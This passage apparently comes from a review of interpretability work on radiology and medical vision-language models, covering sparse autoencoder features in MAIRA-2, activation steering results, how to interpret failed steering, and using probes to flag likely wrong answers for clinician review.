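*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* addresses the narrower question of whether steering features in MAIRA-2 changes what those features are supposed to represent. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer and had GPT-4o describe each feature from the text around its strongest activations. They scored each description by how well it predicted when the feature would be active on new text. Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below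 0.5, no better than guessing. The highest-scoring descriptions included chest tube placement or removal (0.96), but also the use of the word "however" (0.93).

They steered with some of the well-described features on 7,906 studies and reported mixed success. A language model rated how much the intended concept had changed in each steered report and how much everything else had. Both ratings compare the steered report with the unsteered one, not with the image or a radiologist's report. They measure control over the text, so a feature could score perfectly even if steering with it made every report wrong.

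### How to read a failed correction

When steering doesn't improve the answers, the explanation may lie in the experiment or in the model. Each possibility calls for a different test.

| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The code never changes the activations | Use an enormous dose, or a direction already known to work |
| The layer, position or dose is wrong | Repeat the test at other layers, positions and doses |
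| The direction separates cases but has little influence | Choose directions by their effect on the answer |
| The direction also carries other information that the model needs | Count spoiled answers, and ask unrelated questions |
| The model has another copy of the finding | Intervene at several layers and positions together |
| The model doesn't use the finding | Edit the finding in the image and see whether the answer changes |

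It makes sense to check the code first, because every other explanation assumes that the intervention took place. The choice of layer comes next, since the one with the best probe may be a poor place to steer, as Wang and colleagues found with emotions. Concluding that the model does not use the finding requires the most evidence, because an untested layer or direction might have worked.

If an intervention changes many answers but makes as many worse as better, as in Liu's experiments, a stronger one is unlikely to help. Either the direction also encodes something else, or the right adjustment varies from case to case. If the intervention changes nothing at all, as in the sparse autoencoder test on Qwen, the code is the first thing to check.

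Sample size also limits any null result. For one typical version of steering, Liu's 95% interval runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points, and each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting the smallest effect of interest, 2.5 points. Liu argues that 29 results near zero are much stronger evidence together, and puts the odds of getting them at less than one in 10¹⁵ if the true effect were 2.5 points or more. That figure is too extreme because the 29 versions are far from independent, sharing the same questions and many of the same directions. The results still make a large benefit from this kind of steering unlikely in this model.

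### Using the probe as a monitor

Basu et al. and Liu both suggest using a probe to flag answers for human review when steering can't correct them. The probe can run after the model has finished, but it has to work on the cases people actually send. For triage, those are real patient messages, and the AUC of 0.982 is little guarantee that the probe will work on them.

Liu tested this use with a second probe that predicts whether a finished answer is correct. Its AUC was 0.716 on held-out answers from the training questions but only 0.610 on the test questions (95% interval 0.577 to 0.642), where the best of the five simpler measures of uncertainty scored 0.569. Liu attributes most of the drop in the probe's AUC to a lower sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random. Changing an ordinary setting can therefore weaken a monitor, so a hospital would need to check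 it again after each change.

If the system withholds the 40% of answers with the lowest probe scores, accuracy rises from 66.8% on all answers to 72.3% on the rest. It withholds about 509 of the 1,273 answers, of which roughly 211 are wrong and 298 are right. It catches half of the errors, compared with 40% if it withheld answers at random, and sends about a third of the correct answers to a reviewer. This could be worthwhile if review is cheap and errors are serious, but it leaves about 212 wrong answers unflagged.

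Two methods without a probe did at least as well in some respects. Prompting the model to state its confidence gave an AUC of 0.635, although the changed prompt lowered its accuracy by 5.7 points. Taking the majority vote of ten answers raised accuracy to 72.7% with no answers withheld, but required ten times as much computation. Voting helps only when the model's answers vary. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "no" on every pneumothorax film in Kale and Bajwa's test, so it would probably give ten matching answers for most of them. A probe could still flag some of those films.
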